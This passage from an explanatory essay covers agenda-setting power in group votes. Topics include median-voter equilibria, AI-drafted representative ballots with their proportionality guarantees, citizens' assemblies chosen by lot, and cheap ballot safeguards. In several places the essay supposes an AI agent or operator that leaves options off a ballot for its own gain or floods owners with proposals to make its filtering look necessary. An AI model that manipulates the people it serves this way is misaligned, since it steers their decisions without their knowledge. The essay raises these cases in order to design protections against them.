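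The same reasoning works in larger groups. Suppose there are 50 members on each side of the median voter, and one on the right makes a rival proposal. That leaves 50 voters on the left and 49 on the right, so the left has a majority. Voters on the left prefer the median voter's proposal to anything further right, so it wins. A challenger on the left would likewise give the right a majority and lose.

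This protection can fail when the number of members is even. For example, suppose four members sit at −4, −3, 3 and 4 on a scale. In one equilibrium, the two moderates propose −3 and 3, the other two split their votes, and a coin toss decides. In another, the members at −4 and 4 propose their own positions, and the moderates vote.

No member can improve on the second equilibrium by acting alone. If the member at −3 proposes −3, the only remaining voter is the member at 3, who chooses 4. To win that vote, the member at −3 would have to propose something above 2. If harm grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and a member's position, that is worse for them than an even chance of −4 or 4. By the same measure, all four members, including the two at the ends, would be better off if the moderates made the proposals.

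Gersbach shows that a tie-breaking device can remove the extra equilibria. The device could be an artificial voter that votes only when there is a tie, but someone would then have to decide how it votes.

The uniqueness proof applies only when the options lie on one scale. It doesn't hold for the neighbours' original roof cycle, even though the number of neighbours is odd. If Ben alone proposes the patch, Ana can propose doing nothing and win with Chloe's vote. If Ana alone proposes doing nothing, Chloe can propose a new roof and win with Ben's. If Chloe alone proposes the new roof, Ben can propose the patch and win with Ana's. Because there is no median voter, each proposal can be beaten by another. The scheme also assumes that people can't propose from one account and vote from another.

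### Letting an AI draft a representative ballot

A group could ask an AI to write options that cover everybody's views instead of choosing who may propose. Balanced justified representation, a guarantee from Fish and colleagues, would then protect any subgroup of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the number of people in the whole group and *k* the number of options. Each person is assigned one option. The guarantee fails if everyone in such a subgroup would give some other option a certain rating or higher, but rates their assigned option below that level.

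With 100 owners and five places on the ballot, this means any 20 owners who agree closely enough are entitled to an option on it. An operator couldn't leave out what a fifth of the owners wanted just because it would earn less. But this holds only if the AI drafts and predicts perfectly.

The AI can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, unless people's preferences follow some pattern, any practical method with this guarantee must send the AI requests whose length grows in proportion to the number of people. If preferences are regular enough, the AI can work from a random sample instead, and the guarantee then holds with high probability.

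A representative ballot can still leave out the option that a majority would choose. Suppose the 100 owners form five groups of 20. Each group rates its own plan 10 out of 10 and the other groups' plans 2, and everyone rates a compromise plan 7. The method fills the ballot with the five groups' plans, because each satisfies its 20 supporters perfectly. Yet the compromise would beat any of these plans by 80 votes to 20, so owners would still need a way to add it to the ballot.

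The guarantee also ensures very little when there is room for only one statement, because the group with a claim must then include everyone. If Chloe rates a new roof 10, the other two rate it 0, and all three rate the patch 7, the AI may still offer only the new roof. The guarantee would rule this out only if all three rated the new roof below 7. It is therefore more useful for drawing up a list of options than for making the final decision.

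### Dividing the work

Balietti and colleagues point out that the author of a DAO proposal does three jobs that companies often divide. The author sets the agenda as a company's managers do, can recommend an option as firms that advise shareholders do, and can vote for it as a large shareholder does.

An agent's owners could have different parties draft the options, set the default and carry out the result. If the neighbours fix the default for cleaning at €40 before the operator makes its proposal, the most the operator can get is €60. If the company that repairs the roof didn't help write the instruction "patch the roof", it can't have left the wording vague for its own benefit, though it may still exploit the vagueness.

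The best evidence for this comes from governments. When Oregon guaranteed that school districts would keep the previous year's budget if voters rejected a new one, superintendents lost much of their power to threaten voters with closed schools. But dividing the work helps only if the parties are independent. Three AI agents owned by the same company are not independent, and agents from different companies might overlook the same options if they run on the same language model.

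Somebody also has to decide who gets which job and how much each person's views count. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to make these decisions, for example through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

The group could choose such a council by lot. Open websites attract people who like taking part. On Decide Madrid, women, people under 30 and people over 65 were underrepresented. The GovLab therefore recommended a citizens' assembly, with members drawn at random to reflect the population. In 2021, Paris set up a permanent assembly of 100 members, which makes recommendations to the city council and drafts laws.

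A panel needs to be fairly large to reliably include minority views. If a fifth of the owners hold some view, a random panel of ten has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of including none of them. With 20 members, the chance falls to about 1%, but it is still about 36% for a view held by one owner in 20. Drawing fixed numbers from each age group or floor of the building would help if people's views vary with age or floor.

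Whoever chairs a panel, briefs it or summarises its discussion can influence the questions it writes. The facilitators in the charity experiment changed where the money went even though they had no vote. If the same AI agent briefed the panel, wrote its questions and carried out the result, the lottery would add little protection.

### Cleaning up the ballot

Some safeguards cost almost nothing, because they change only what voters see or when they can vote again. The evidence for them varies:

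| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the options for each voter | Random ballot orders in Californian elections |
| Hide the running tally until voting ends | Experiments on how earlier ratings affect later ones, but only correlations from DAOs |
| Hide the author's own vote | Only correlations from DAOs |
| Publish the rejected options | No direct test |
| Let voters reopen a decision | Mathematical models, and repeated school votes in Oregon |

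Shuffling the options is the best-supported countermeasure. People still favour the first option, but each option is equally likely to be first, so the ballot's author can't exploit the advantage. An agent can easily shuffle the list separately for each voter. The exception is options with a natural order, such as amounts of money, where shuffling would only make the ballot harder to read.

Hiding the author's vote could make decisions worse if the author knows more than the other voters. The ballot could include the author's reasons while keeping their vote secret.

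The tally also needs to stay hidden from the operator, who would otherwise gain the same advantage that company managers have in close votes. The votes would have to stay encrypted until voting ends.

Publishing rejected options makes gatekeeping visible, but a complete list may be too long to be useful. If Botto published the tens of thousands of images that its taste model rejects each week, nobody would look through them. It could instead add 20 unmarked random rejects to the weekly vote. If voters liked these about as much as the selected images, the model would be little better than chance at picking images voters like.

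The right to reopen a decision can help either side. In the models with no final round, voters protect each other because the setter might later propose taking more. But in Oregon, superintendents called a second vote after a defeat, usually without asking for much less, and most of them won it. Owners are better protected if any of them can call another vote on a plan that passed, while the operator has to wait before repeating a proposal that failed. Another vote can't undo work already done, such as a roofer removing the tiles. Owners also have to use the right, and few Habermolt users ever revised their agents' opinions.

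### When voters can't read everything

One could reply that somebody always has to set the agenda, because voters have little time. The large number of proposals in Madrid supports this. *Building an open infrastructure for civic participation* argues for fewer proposals and more voting, since suggesting an idea is easier than searching through thousands of others. According to *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy* (2021), people with too much information fall back on rules of thumb, which makes systematic errors more likely. Janssens and Van De Putte cite studies of search engines showing that most people never look past the first page of results.

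This is a good argument for a short ballot, but not for letting the operator decide what goes on it. The owners can do much of the filtering themselves if each reads a different part of the list. Suppose 1,000 owners each spend ten minutes a week reading proposals, at 30 seconds per proposal. That makes 20,000 readings, enough to give each of 400 proposals 50 randomly chosen readers. A sample of 50 usually measures support to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to discard proposals that hardly anyone likes. The rest can go to a second round with more readers.

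The reply is also weaker in small groups. Ana, Ben and Chloe can easily read ten quotes for a roof, so lack of time doesn't justify an agent showing them only two.

An AI agent can also create the overload that seems to make its filtering necessary. If it drafts 28,000 proposals, the same 1,000 owners can't read them all, even with only one reader per proposal. Limiting how many proposals the agent and each owner may submit would keep the list short without letting anyone choose what is on it, as long as nobody can get around the limit by opening more accounts.
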